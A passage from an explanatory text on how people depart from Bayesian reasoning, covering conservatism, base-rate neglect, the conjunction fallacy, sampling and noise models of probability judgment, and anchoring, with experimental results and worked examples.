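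Each red chip is 7/3 times as probable if the bag is mostly red, and each blue chip is 7/3 times as probable if it is mostly blue. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The remaining four red chips give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, that the bag is mostly red, which is a probability of about 97%. An answer of 70% would be right after a single red chip. The tendency to revise too little became known as conservatism.

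Part of the trouble is that people attend to the wrong feature of the sample. In problems like this one, the correct answer depends only on the difference between the two colours, so two red chips out of two are exactly as informative as 51 out of 100. To most of us the first sample feels much stronger. Kahneman and Tversky tested this in 1972 with two decks of cards. Two-thirds of the cards in deck A carried one mark, and two-thirds of those in deck B carried another. In three of the problems, two-thirds of the sample favoured deck A, but the size of the sample varied:

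| Cards favouring deck A | Correct probability of deck A | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 80% | 68% |
| 8 of 12 | 94% | 70% |
| 40 of 60 | 99.9999% | 70% |

These results are unusually stark. In most other experiments people take some account of sample size, though less than they should.

Conservatism could also arise because people misjudge the likelihoods they update from. Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards (1968) asked participants to judge which bag a sample of chips had come from and to estimate how often each possible sample would turn up. For samples of five and especially eight chips, participants spread their probabilities too evenly, as if unusual samples were more common than they are. Their answers about the bags mostly matched what Bayes' rule implies given those mistaken likelihoods.

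This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people also revise too little after seeing a single chip, whose likelihood is just the proportion of that color in the bag. Some people may dislike giving answers close to 0 or 100%, but that can't explain everything either. Three red chips out of three and ten out of seventeen both leave a surplus of three red chips, so Bayes' rule requires the same answer for both, yet participants in an experiment by Dale Griffin and Tversky were less confident after the larger sample.

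### Engineers, lawyers and cabs

Conservative reasoners stay too close to their priors. Kahneman and Tversky (1973) described what looks like the opposite mistake. They asked people to judge whether a man called Jack was an engineer or a lawyer. Jack was 45, careful and ambitious, uninterested in politics, and fond of carpentry and mathematical puzzles. They told one group that his description was drawn at random from a set describing 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told another group that the set described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers.

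However strongly a taste for mathematical puzzles favours engineering, the odds that Jack is an engineer should be about 5.4 times as high in the first group as in the second, since (70/30) ÷ (30/70) = 5.4. But the participants almost ignored the base rates. Averaged over Jack and four similar cases, their answers were about 55% in the first group and 50% in the second, which makes the odds only 1.2 times as high.

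People did understand the base rates, because they gave them as their answer when they had no description. But when Kahneman and Tversky described a man called Dick in terms meant to fit both professions equally well, the median answer was 50% in both groups. Later researchers often replicated the result for informative descriptions like Jack's, but had mixed results with uninformative ones like Dick's. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge by representativeness, meaning how closely Jack resembles a typical engineer, which base rates don't affect. They later used the same idea to explain the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate two things together as more probable than one of them alone.

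Their cab problem states all the numbers. In a certain city 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness says it was Green. Tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time in such conditions. The probability that the cab was Green is:

(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 = 0.41

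When the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel put this problem to high school graduates, only about 10% came close to 41%. The most common answer, given by 36% of them, was 80%, the witness's accuracy.

Bar-Hillel argued that people set a base rate aside when it seems less relevant than the other information. Small changes to the cab problem support this. People neglected the base rate far less often when told that Blue cabs were involved in 85% of the city's cab accidents, which suggests that Blue drivers are reckless. The neglect also largely disappeared when the witness had not seen the cab but remembered hearing an intercom, which 80% of Green cabs and 20% of Blue cabs had.

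The answer of 80% is Bayesian only for a person whose prior is 0.5. Someone could defend it by saying that a city's total number of cabs is a poor guide to which ones were on that street that night, but people neglect the base rate even in versions where 99% of the cabs are Blue. That defence doesn't apply to draws from a bag. In another of Griffin and Tversky's problems, participants knew that a sample had a 90% chance of coming from a source that produced one result 60% of the time, and a 10% chance of coming from a source that produced it 40% of the time. That result came up in six of ten draws, which should raise the credence in the first source from 90% to about 95%. The median answer was 70%, lower than the 90% participants had been given, even though the draws favoured the first source.

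### One equation for both errors

In 1980 the economist David Grether published a way to measure both mistakes at once. In John's medical example, the posterior odds were the prior odds multiplied by 19, the likelihood ratio of a positive test. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, and Grether's equation then gives each term a weight:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

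Bayes' rule requires a = b = 1. If b is 0.5, a person treats evidence that favours a hypothesis by 16 to 1 as if it favoured it by 4 to 1. If a is 0, the person treats every prior as 50%.

This equation can describe the earlier examples. In Edwards's chip problem, the two bags are equally likely at the start, so the log prior odds are zero and only b matters. An answer of 70% implies that b is 0.25, and an answer of 80% implies that it is about 0.41. In Jack's case, both groups read the same description, so the difference between their answers depends only on a, which is about 0.12. The most common answer to the cab problem corresponds to a = 0 and b = 1.

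The equation also shows that conservatism and base-rate neglect are compatible, because people can give too little weight to both the prior and the evidence. The two look like opposites only if we ask which one people weight more. Someone with a = b = 0.5 would put the probability of a Green cab at 46%. Her answer is too high because she underweights the base rate, but it would be even higher if she didn't also underweight the witness's report.

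Benjamin estimated the average weights from decades of experiments with chips, balls and cards:

| How participants received the evidence | Weight on the prior (a) | Weight on the evidence (b) |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| All at once, with payment for accuracy | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| One piece at a time | 0.88 | 0.53 |

Every weight is below 1. The paid and unpaid participants mostly took part in different experiments, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of money, but it shows that both errors persist when people are paid for accuracy.

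The weights vary with sample size and payment. The figure of 0.20 comes mainly from samples of several draws, and b falls as samples grow. For a single draw it averages 0.70, or 0.86 with payment. The averages also hide differences between people. In several of the experiments that presented evidence piece by piece, between a third and a half of participants did not change their answer at all when they received a new piece.

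Even a weight of 0.88 on the prior matters if a person applies it repeatedly. Each posterior becomes the next prior, so every new piece of evidence discounts all the earlier ones again. After ten more pieces, an old one keeps only about 28% of its original influence. A Bayesian who kept drawing chips from the same bag would eventually become almost certain which bag it was, but someone who discounted this way would keep wavering however many chips she saw. So although base-rate neglect makes people jump to conclusions after one striking piece of evidence, it makes them underconfident after many.

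### Choosing well with the wrong credences

A person with a = b = 0.5 reports the wrong probabilities but always picks the more probable hypothesis, because halving the log odds doesn't change their sign. So people should look more Bayesian when experimenters ask only which hypothesis is more probable.

They do. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed experiments with bingo cages that economists ran in the 1990s and 2000s. In the largest, students at four Californian universities and colleges learned the proportions of two kinds of ball in each of two cages, and the chance that a die or similar device would select each cage. They saw six balls drawn from the selected cage and said which cage they thought it was. The reanalysis measured each participant's efficiency, which is their probability of choosing correctly divided by that of a perfect Bayesian. Average efficiency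 was above 96%. Paying the Californian students for correct answers made almost no difference.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds. If a perfect Bayesian is right 80% of the time, random guessing still has an efficiency of 62.5%. Mistakes in close cases also lower efficiency very little, since both cages are then almost equally likely.

People also differ widely from one another, which the average doesn't show. Mu and colleagues fitted a version of Grether's equation with added random error, and assumed that the participants belonged to a few types, each with its own weights. They added types until another one no longer improved the fit enough to justify it. The most efficient type made nearly the same choices as a perfect Bayesian. A significant share of participants did worse, some because they gave the sample too much weight relative to the prior and others because they gave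 it too little. Bayes' rule was still the best single model of the whole group.

But people's choices are weak evidence of their credences. Mu and colleagues compared two imaginary participants who would choose almost identically. One had weights of 0.8 on both the prior and the evidence. The other had weights of 0.008, so she would hardly ever report a probability far from 50%, but her choices were much less noisy. A student of the most efficient type might therefore have credences much closer to 50% than Bayes' rule requires.

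### Weak and strong evidence

Psychologists' experiments have mostly found that people react too little to evidence, while economists often find that they react too much. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, note that surveys of economic and financial forecasts predominantly show overreaction. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, suggest that the strength of the evidence may explain much of this disagreement. Earlier experimenters had used strong evidence. In the comparable experiments with a single draw from a bag, the more common colour always made up at least 60% of the contents.

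Augenblick and colleagues recruited 500 people online and tested a much wider range of evidence strengths. A computer chose a green or a purple deck with equal probability and showed one card from it. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds, in mirror-image proportions. The more common suit made up anywhere from just over half to about 95% of the deck. Each person judged twelve such cards. On average, people treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. They switched from overreaction to underreaction when the more common suit made up about 64% of the deck.

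On the curve the researchers fitted to these answers, a card that should lead to a credence of 95% leads to about 88%, while one that should lead to 51% leads to about 52%. Treating very weak evidence as twice as strong as it is therefore shifts a single judgment by only about one percentage point. The error would matter more to someone who often receives weak evidence, such as an investor who checks prices every day.

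The proposed explanation is that people can see which way the evidence points but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. Someone in that position would sensibly adjust their estimate towards a middling strength, and so overrate weak evidence and underrate strong evidence. If this is right, the effect should be larger in people whose estimates are rougher. It was larger in people who gave less consistent answers, did worse on a short reasoning test, or had had less practice at the task. In a second experiment, it was also larger in people who said they were less sure of their answers. When the decks were identical and the card was therefore uninformative, 96% of answers were exactly 50%, so people were not just avoiding that number.

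The second experiment, also with 500 people, varied the prior by using two, three or four decks, only one of which was green. The overreaction and underreaction reappeared, but the estimated weight on the prior was about 0.98, much closer to 1 than in Benjamin's averages. The researchers chose this design to make the prior easy to grasp, which may be why people used it so well.

The pattern found with card decks also appeared when another 500 participants, all basketball fans, estimated a team's chances of winning as an imaginary game unfolded. A basket should change that estimate little in the first quarter and a lot in the fourth. The fans overreacted to early baskets and underreacted to late ones.

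Real markets are harder to judge, because no one knows the correct probability. The researchers used the fact that, for any Bayesian, the squared changes in a credence p must on average add up to the fall in uncertainty, measured by p × (1 − p). For example, if a credence moves from 0.5 to 0.6, the squared change is 0.01, and uncertainty falls by 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. Credences that keep moving without getting closer to 0 or 1 fail this test. In data from about 260,000 sporting events and about 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index, the probabilities implied by prices moved too much when the outcome was far off. Near the end, they generally moved by the right amount or too little. Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so they are weaker evidence about beliefs than the experiments are.

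Besides strength, the complexity of the situation may affect whether people overreact. It does in a model by Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, where people attend to whatever stands out and process it imprecisely.

### Two hundred rounds of feedback

Most of these experiments give people little chance to discover their mistakes. If base-rate neglect came only from inexperience, it should fade as people see outcomes. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested this with the numbers from the cab problem. Of 100 projects, 15 were successes and 85 were failures. A computer picked one at random and ran a test that was right 80% of the time. Participants stated the probability of success given a positive result and given a negative one, then learned the actual test result and whether the project was a success. They did this for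 200 rounds, with a record of all past rounds on the screen.

At the start, 56% of the 64 students in this group ignored the base rate completely, and fewer than 5% gave the Bayesian answers. The students' average estimate of the chance of success after a positive test was 64%. After 200 rounds it had fallen to 54%, still well above the correct 41%. So on average they still thought a project with a positive test was more likely to succeed than fail, although they had watched most such projects fail.

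Another 64 students did the same task without being told how many projects were successes or how accurate the test was. They could only guess at first, but after 200 rounds their average answer was 46%. Being told both figures had left the first group further from the right answer, even though the figures were all they needed to calculate it.

The main reason seems to be misplaced confidence. In another version of the experiment, the researchers told students after the first round if their answers were wrong, but not what the right answers were. Their average answer fell to 43% by the end. In other versions, students could lock in their answers and stop looking at the results. Only about half of those who knew the base rate and the test's accuracy chose to see more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those who didn't. Attention and effort mattered too. When the screen showed a running summary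 of how often projects had succeeded after each test result, the average answer fell to 44% among students who knew the base rate and accuracy, and to 41% among those who didn't.

Some students learned more than the answer to one problem. When all the students were given a final problem with new numbers, those who had known the original numbers came closer to the Bayesian answer than the others did, though a fair amount of base-rate neglect remained.

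### Counting cases

Students who had only the record of past rounds did fairly well, which fits a long-standing reply to the evidence for base-rate neglect. Some psychologists argue that human minds evolved to learn from cases they encountered one by one, not from percentages, and that experiments with percentages therefore underestimate how well people reason.

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage made the best-known case for this in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995). They rewrote problems in natural frequencies, which are the counts a person would get by observing a group and sorting its members. In this format, the cab problem might read: "Out of every 100 cabs, 15 are Green, and the witness would call 12 of those Green. The other 85 are Blue, and the witness would call 17 of those Green. Of all the cabs the witness would call Green, how many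 really are?" The answer is 12 out of 29, or 41%. John's medical example used the same format, with a group of 4,000 people.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students 15 problems in different formats. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with ordinary probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies. In 2017 Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined the results of 35 articles and estimated lower average success rates, 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Aron Barbey and Steven Sloman had concluded in an earlier review that frequencies reduce base-rate neglect but don't eliminate it.

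The improvement is large enough to show that the mistakes depend heavily on how a problem is presented. A doctor who makes a mistake with percentages may well reach the right answer from counts, which is a good reason to give doctors and patients counts. The improvement is also evidence against the idea that people give base rates the same weight in every problem.

Natural frequencies also make the problem easier, so people's success with them doesn't show that the mind has a Bayesian procedure that only works on frequencies. With percentages, a person has to multiply each likelihood by the right base rate, add the results and divide. With natural frequencies, 12 and 17 already reflect the base rate, so the person only has to compare 12 with 12 + 17. Someone could do this correctly without knowing how much weight a prior deserves. The format also makes it clear that the 12 cabs are part of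 the 29, which might help any reasoner, however its mind had evolved.

Counts help much less if the reader still has to do the multiplication. Saying that the witness is right about 80 of every 100 Green cabs and 80 of every 100 Blue ones gives frequencies, but they don't reflect how many cabs of each colour there are. The students in the project experiment were similarly given a base rate in whole numbers and a percentage for the test's accuracy, and most began by ignoring the base rate.

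## Can a mind that approximates Bayes make errors of probability?

The conjunction fallacy is a more basic error than giving a base rate too little weight. People who commit it judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, which can be ruled out without any arithmetic. A mind that only approximated the right calculation would still make mistakes, though one this basic seems hard to reconcile with any Bayesian account of the mind. Some psychologists have worked out which mistakes to expect from such an approximation.

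### Linda the bank teller

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second cannot be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it.

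Tversky and Kahneman again attributed the error to representativeness, since Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. When they removed the description and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

Critics have often replied that the students read the question differently. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and then the popular answer is no mistake. Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated this and tried other versions:

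| Version | Share favouring "feminist bank teller" |
|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 85% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 82% |
| Rate, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on | 56% |
| Rate each statement (graduate students with several statistics courses) | 36% |

The "whether or not" wording rules out the reading "bank teller but not a feminist", and the bet does not mention probability. The fallacy was less common in both versions, but most people still committed it.

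The fallacy also appears in problems with no "and" to misread. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times. Students could win $25 if a sequence they had picked came up. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. Whenever the longer sequence comes up, so does the shorter one, yet 65% of the students who played for real money picked the longer one. The longer sequence has a larger share of green, so it looks more like the die. Experts made the error too, with physicians ranking a typical symptom together with a rare one as more likely than the rare one alone in 91% of cases. Of the 62 physicians whom the researchers asked, 60 said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

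Wording still strongly affects how often people commit the conjunction fallacy. In a question about a health survey, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. The figure fell to 25% when the question asked how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11% when students also estimated how many were over 55. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reviews later work and reports that experiments designed to prevent misreadings usually find the fallacy in 10% to 50% of answers. The error is therefore real, but less common than the famous 85% suggests.

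### A ball, a cannonball and a hole

The Linda problem involves social stereotypes, where we might expect people to reason loosely. People seem more likely to reason well about probability in intuitive physics, the everyday ability to predict how objects will move. Ullman (2026), in *Intuitive Physics*, notes that people can quickly predict how things will fall, slide and crash without training, though they also make systematic mistakes.

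A leading theory is that people approximate Bayesian inference by mental simulation. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, gives the example of someone looking at a tower of bricks and wondering if it will collapse. According to the theory, she estimates the bricks' positions and weights, then imagines what happens next. Her estimates are imprecise, so she may repeat the simulation with slightly different ones. If the tower falls in three runs out of four, she puts the probability of a collapse at 75%.

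Anyone who counted runs in this way would obey the conjunction rule, because every run in which the tower falls to the left is also a run in which it falls. With a fresh set of runs for each question, chance could sometimes make the estimate for falling to the left higher than the estimate for falling, but this should not happen consistently.

Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020) found that people judged two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, which violates the rules of probability. They showed 60 people short animations in which a pink ball dropped towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew across the scene. Each clip stopped after about 0.7 seconds, before the two could meet. On one viewing, participants judged how likely the ball was to end up on the grass. On another, they judged how likely the cannonball was to hit the ball and the ball then to end up on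 the grass. The average answers were 37.4% and 44.7% respectively, and 72% of participants rated the second event higher on average. A second experiment, with 180 people, varied the wording to rule out several misreadings, such as taking the question to mean "if the cannonball hits the ball, how likely is the ball to end up on the grass?" The error also appeared in a third experiment, which used different scenes.

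Bass and colleagues (2022) defended simulation by proposing that people simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant. Someone asked only where a ball will land may leave out a cannonball that could hit it, while a question about a collision forces her to include it. Suppose the cannonball has a 50% chance of hitting the ball, and the ball lands on the grass 90% of the time if hit and 10% of the time if missed. The true probability that the ball lands on the grass is 0.5, and the probability that it is hit and lands on the grass is 0.45. A person who forgets the cannonball half the time will put the first probability at only 0.3, the average of 0.1 and 0.5, so the conjunction will seem more likely to her than the ball landing on the grass at all. The model accounted well for the size of the error.

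This saves effort but makes judgments less consistent, and how much less depends on which objects a person leaves out. That may help explain why the error does not appear everywhere. The follow-up study *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found it in some new physical tasks but not in others. In *Limited Domain Structure for Conjunction Errors*, Ludwin-Peery compared problems about people, physics and pure chance, and found that the sizes of the errors were related only within some clusters of problems. So a single explanation may not cover both Linda and the cannonball. In *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics*, Ludwin-Peery and three colleagues go further and doubt that people reason about physics by simulation at all.

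### Too many hypotheses to check

Simulation is one answer to a problem that any Bayesian account of the mind must face. The sum that gives P(E) in Bayes' theorem has a term for every hypothesis. John's blood test involved only two. If a patient might have any combination of 30 diseases, a doctor has 2³⁰ hypotheses to consider, which is more than a billion. Ten more diseases would multiply that by about a thousand. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the work grows so fast that no realistic gain in speed could keep up. Shortcuts exist for problems with a simple enough structure, but not for every problem.

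Statisticians often avoid the sum by sampling. They draw hypotheses at random, each with probability equal to its posterior probability, and then count. If three of ten sampled combinations include pneumonia, the estimate for pneumonia is 0.3. The typical error depends on the number of samples, not the number of hypotheses. If the true figure is 0.3, the typical error is about 0.14 with 10 independent samples and 0.05 with 100.

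A family of methods called Markov chain Monte Carlo can sample from a posterior without calculating it first, by comparing two hypotheses at a time. The procedure starts from any hypothesis and generates a new one by making a small change, such as adding one disease. It multiplies prior by likelihood for each of the two. If the new product is larger, it moves to the new hypothesis. If the new product is only a quarter as large, it moves a quarter of the time. The procedure can skip calculating P(E), because P(E) would divide both products equally. After enough steps, it visits each hypothesis roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

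A mind could approximate Bayesian inference by remembering or imagining one case after another, without representing a probability. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater argue in *The Bayesian Sampler* (2020) that this is the best way to understand many Bayesian models in psychology. This process would explain probability matching, for instance, if people imagine a single outcome and act on it.

Sampling can also go wrong in predictable ways, because some cases come to mind more easily than others. Tversky and Kahneman asked students how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect to find in four pages of a novel. The median answer was 13.4. Other students, asked about seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, gave a median of 4.7. All the "-ing" words have "n" as the sixth letter, so the second figure should have been at least as high as the first. But it is much easier to think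 of words by their ending than by their sixth letter.

### Memories with random errors

Uneven memory cannot explain every error, and two models show how errors could arise even if people sampled fairly. Tversky and Kahneman had considered the idea that people's beliefs are coherent but distorted by random error. They quoted the statistician Dennis Lindley's remark that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out", but said they suspected that the underlying beliefs were incoherent too. Costello and Watts in effect agreed with Lindley.

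In their model, probability theory plus noise, a person who wants to know how often it rains recalls a set of days and counts the rainy ones. The only flaw is that she misreads each memory with a small probability d, and takes a wet day for a dry one or a dry day for a wet one. If the proportion of rainy days in her memory is p, her average estimate will be:

(1 − 2d) × p + d

If d is 0.1, she will on average judge an event of probability 0.1 to have probability 0.18, and one of probability 0.9 to have probability 0.82. Random misreadings do not cancel out, because when an event is rare, she has many more chances to count a case where it didn't happen than to miss one where it did. The model therefore predicts that people's estimates will stay away from 0 and 1, as they usually do.

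It also predicts that separate estimates for several possibilities will add up to too much. Suppose four mutually exclusive causes of death each have a probability of 0.1. With the same d, the separate estimates add up to 0.72, while the estimate for "one of these four" is 0.42. When two possibilities cover every case, such as rain and no rain, the errors cancel and the estimates add up to 1 on average. Experiments have found both patterns.

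The conjunction fallacy arises in the model because each estimate varies randomly around its average. If nearly all cases of one event are also cases of the other, the average estimates for that event and for the conjunction are close, and chance will often reverse their order. It cannot do so more than half the time, because the average for the conjunction is never the higher of the two. The 85% rate for Linda exceeds this limit, but the rates in the better-controlled experiments mostly do not. To explain why the rate varies so widely between conjunctions, Costello and Watts (2017) later allowed more misreadings for conjunctions than for single events. This removes the limit, because the average for a conjunction can then exceed the average for one of its parts.

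The most distinctive test uses combinations of judgments in which the noise should cancel. By the rules of probability, for any two events A and B:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Suppose the four probabilities are 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7. With d at 0.1, the average estimates are 0.34, 0.58, 0.26 and 0.66. All four are wrong, but the total, 0.34 + 0.58 − 0.26 − 0.66, is still zero because the misreadings add d twice and subtract it twice. The total is zero for any events and any value of d, so the prediction can't be adjusted to fit the data.

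Costello and Watts checked this with 83 people who had estimated the chances of kinds of weather in Ireland, such as "cloudy", "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold", on a scale from 0 to 100. The participants committed the conjunction fallacy in 49% of cases, yet the combination averaged 0.66 points, very close to zero. In a second experiment, with 66 people, it averaged −3.90, and another combination that should also be zero averaged 3.82. Costello and Watts emphasize that the two together average −0.01, but that is partly luck. Each set had 594 values, and if we treat them as independent, both averages are more than three standard errors from zero, so the cancellation, though good, was not perfect.

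Other combinations should leave some noise behind. For example, adding the estimates for "A and B" and "A and not B", then subtracting the estimate for A, should give d. Costello and Watts tested four combinations that should equal d and two that should equal 2d. The first four had similar averages, and the other two had averages close to twice as large. People with higher values of d also committed the conjunction fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers calculated d partly from the same conjunction estimates, so someone who overrated conjunctions for any reason would tend to score high on both.

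Costello and Watts argue that rules of thumb could produce the cancellation only if their errors balanced precisely. Håkan Nilsson, Peter Juslin and Anders Winman pointed out in 2016 that the errors of at least one simple rule do. Suppose people judge "A and B" by averaging the two probabilities with two-thirds of the weight on the lower one, and judge "A or B" with two-thirds of the weight on the higher one. For probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, the answers are 0.4 and 0.5. They add up to 0.9, just as 0.3 and 0.6 do, so the combination is exactly zero. The cancellation therefore does not show that people follow probability theory. Better evidence against averaging comes from how often people commit the conjunction fallacy. An average always lies above the lower of two different numbers, so the rule predicts the fallacy at least half the time, but for some conjunctions people commit it much less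 often than that.

### Hedging a small sample

The Bayesian sampler of Zhu and colleagues produces similar errors without any misreading. Its starting point is that small samples can be misleading. Suppose you remember throwing a ball at a coconut once, and you hit it. The proportion of hits in your memory is 100%, but one throw is too little evidence to make you certain of hitting it next time. A Bayesian would combine the sample with a prior about how probable such events tend to be.

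In the model, the prior has the same effect as adding b imaginary successes and b imaginary failures to the sample. When b is 1, the prior treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and one hit in one throw gives an estimate of (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or two-thirds. If a person draws N samples of an event to which her mind in effect assigns probability p, she will on average find N × p successes, so her average judgment is:

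(N × p + b) / (N + 2b)

This formula also pulls estimates towards 0.5, and it pulls harder when the sample is small. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people draw fewer samples for conjunctions, because they have to check each one for two things. For example, an event might have a probability of 0.05, and a conjunction that includes it a probability of 0.04. With b at 1 and 10 samples, the average judgment of the single event is 1.5 / 12, or 0.125. With only 4 samples, the average judgment of the conjunction is 1.16 / 6, or 0.193. The conjunction seems more likely, although the person has sampled fairly and allowed for her uncertainty. If she had drawn 10 samples for the conjunction too, her average judgment of it would have been 0.117, correctly below that of the single event.

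On this account, the fallacy is a side effect of a sensible adjustment for small samples. The adjustment makes estimates more accurate overall, provided the prior is roughly right. People who drew a new sample for every question would rarely be perfectly coherent even without the adjustment, so they would lose little coherence by making it.

However, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the precaution is not the best one available. Nobody can consistently treat every probability as equally likely for A, for "A and B" and for "A and not B", since A's probability is the sum of the other two. A consistent prior would add imaginary cases to each of the four combinations of A and B. With one imaginary case for each combination, the single event in the example would get 2.5 / 14, or 0.179, and the conjunction would get 1.16 / 8, or 0.145, even with only 4 samples, so the fallacy would disappear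 from the averages. The sampler therefore explains the error only if people use the same rough prior for every question. Zhu and colleagues think they might, because it is often unclear whether a question concerns a single event or a conjunction, and one rule is simpler than several.

### Testing the models

The two models give identical average judgments of single events whenever d = b / (N + 2b). They also agree on conjunctions if the extra misreadings in one model have the same effect on the average as the smaller samples in the other. The results that Costello and Watts collected therefore support both models.

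The models differ about conditional probabilities. To judge how likely frost is when it is icy, a person in the noise model counts icy days and then counts the frosty ones among them, misreading some days on both counts. In the Bayesian sampler, she imagines only icy days and adjusts the result as she would for any other question. Consider a combination that should equal zero:

P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B) − P(A)

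The two models differ in what they predict when people's estimates are combined as P(A|B)P(B) + P(A|not B)P(not B) − P(A), which probability theory requires to equal zero. The noise model predicts an average of zero. The Bayesian sampler, which pulls each estimate toward 0.5 with a prior of strength b, predicts a positive average if A and B are rare and usually occur together, and a negative one if they are common and usually occur together. For instance, if ice and frost each have a probability of 0.1 and 80% of icy days are frosty, the sampler predicts an average of about 0.04 with 10 samples per estimate and b = 1.

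Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about icy and frosty weather, which is rare in England, and about "normal" and "typical" weather, which is common. They calculated four combinations of this kind for each pair, and seven of the eight results differed from zero in the direction that the sampler predicts. The sampler also gave the best fit to the average judgments of 40 students, and the noise model to those of 18. Another experiment asked 84 students about only loosely related events, such as cold and rain. Both models predicted results near zero, so the combinations could not distinguish between them, but the sampler still fitted the average judgments of about 62% of the students better.

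These results count against one account of how people judge conditional probabilities more than against noise itself. As Zhu and colleagues point out, if people imagined only icy days and then misread some of them, the noise model would give the same averages as the sampler. The fits to individual answers were less clear. The sampler did better when the researchers assumed people drew at most 17 samples. When they allowed 24 or more, it lost its advantage, and in the second experiment the noise model fitted significantly more of the students.

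The variation in a person's answers when she judges the same thing repeatedly may be a better way to separate the models. If she thinks an event is impossible, it never turns up in her samples, so the sampling model predicts the same low answer every time. In the noise model, the number of misreadings changes from one attempt to the next, and so does the answer. Joakim Sundh, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2023) compared the averages and the variability of people's judgments and found that they fitted a model in which people adjust a small sample using a prior. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) then extended the model to choices, confidence and response times. In this version, each sample resembles the one before it, as when a person listing animals names several pets in a row.

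Both models also have rivals that reject ordinary probability theory. One uses the mathematics of quantum physics, without claiming that the brain is a quantum device. It assumes that thinking about one question changes a person's state of mind before the next, so the order of the questions matters. *Surprising rationality in probability judgment* (Costello, Watts and Fisher, 2018) reports four experiments testing this model against the noise model. According to Zhu and colleagues, the noise model has matched several of the key combinations better than the quantum model, but the simple Bayesian sampler cannot explain effects of question order.

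Another rival explanation is that people commit the fallacy when the evidence supports the added detail, as Linda's past supports her being a feminist. Crupi and Tentori (2016), who have defended this view, criticized the noise model's explanation. One finding in their favor is that people sometimes rank two details one way when they take the rest of the story as given, and the opposite way when they judge each detail together with it. Pulling every estimate towards the middle by the same rule cannot reverse a ranking. Costello and Watts replied that the noise model can produce the reversal with suitable settings, but the Bayesian sampler in its simple form cannot. However, Zhu and colleagues report that the fallacy has been less common when the evidence supports the added detail more strongly.

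### Stopping early

Sampling may also explain anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number a person has just considered. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

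Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues proposed in 2018 that people treat the anchor as the starting point of a search like Markov chain Monte Carlo. Early steps stay close to the anchor, so a person who stops early gives an answer biased towards it. Stopping early may still be right, because each further step takes time and improves the answer less than the one before.

Suppose an anchor is 20 points from the answer a full calculation would give, and each step removes a fifth of the remaining gap on average. If taking one more step is as bad as being wrong by one more point, it is best to stop after seven steps, with a gap of about 4 points left. If errors matter twice as much, it is best to stop after ten steps, with a gap of about 2. The model therefore predicts more anchoring when people are in a hurry and less when accuracy matters more to them. If people cannot tell how far off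 an anchor is and always take the same number of steps, an anchor twice as far away leaves twice the gap.

It is less clear why anyone would start from a number that a wheel has picked at random. Jake Spicer and colleagues at the University of Warwick also reported in 2022 that people's estimates sometimes move away from the comparison number (repulsion) as well as towards it (anchoring). Stopping early does not by itself explain repulsion.

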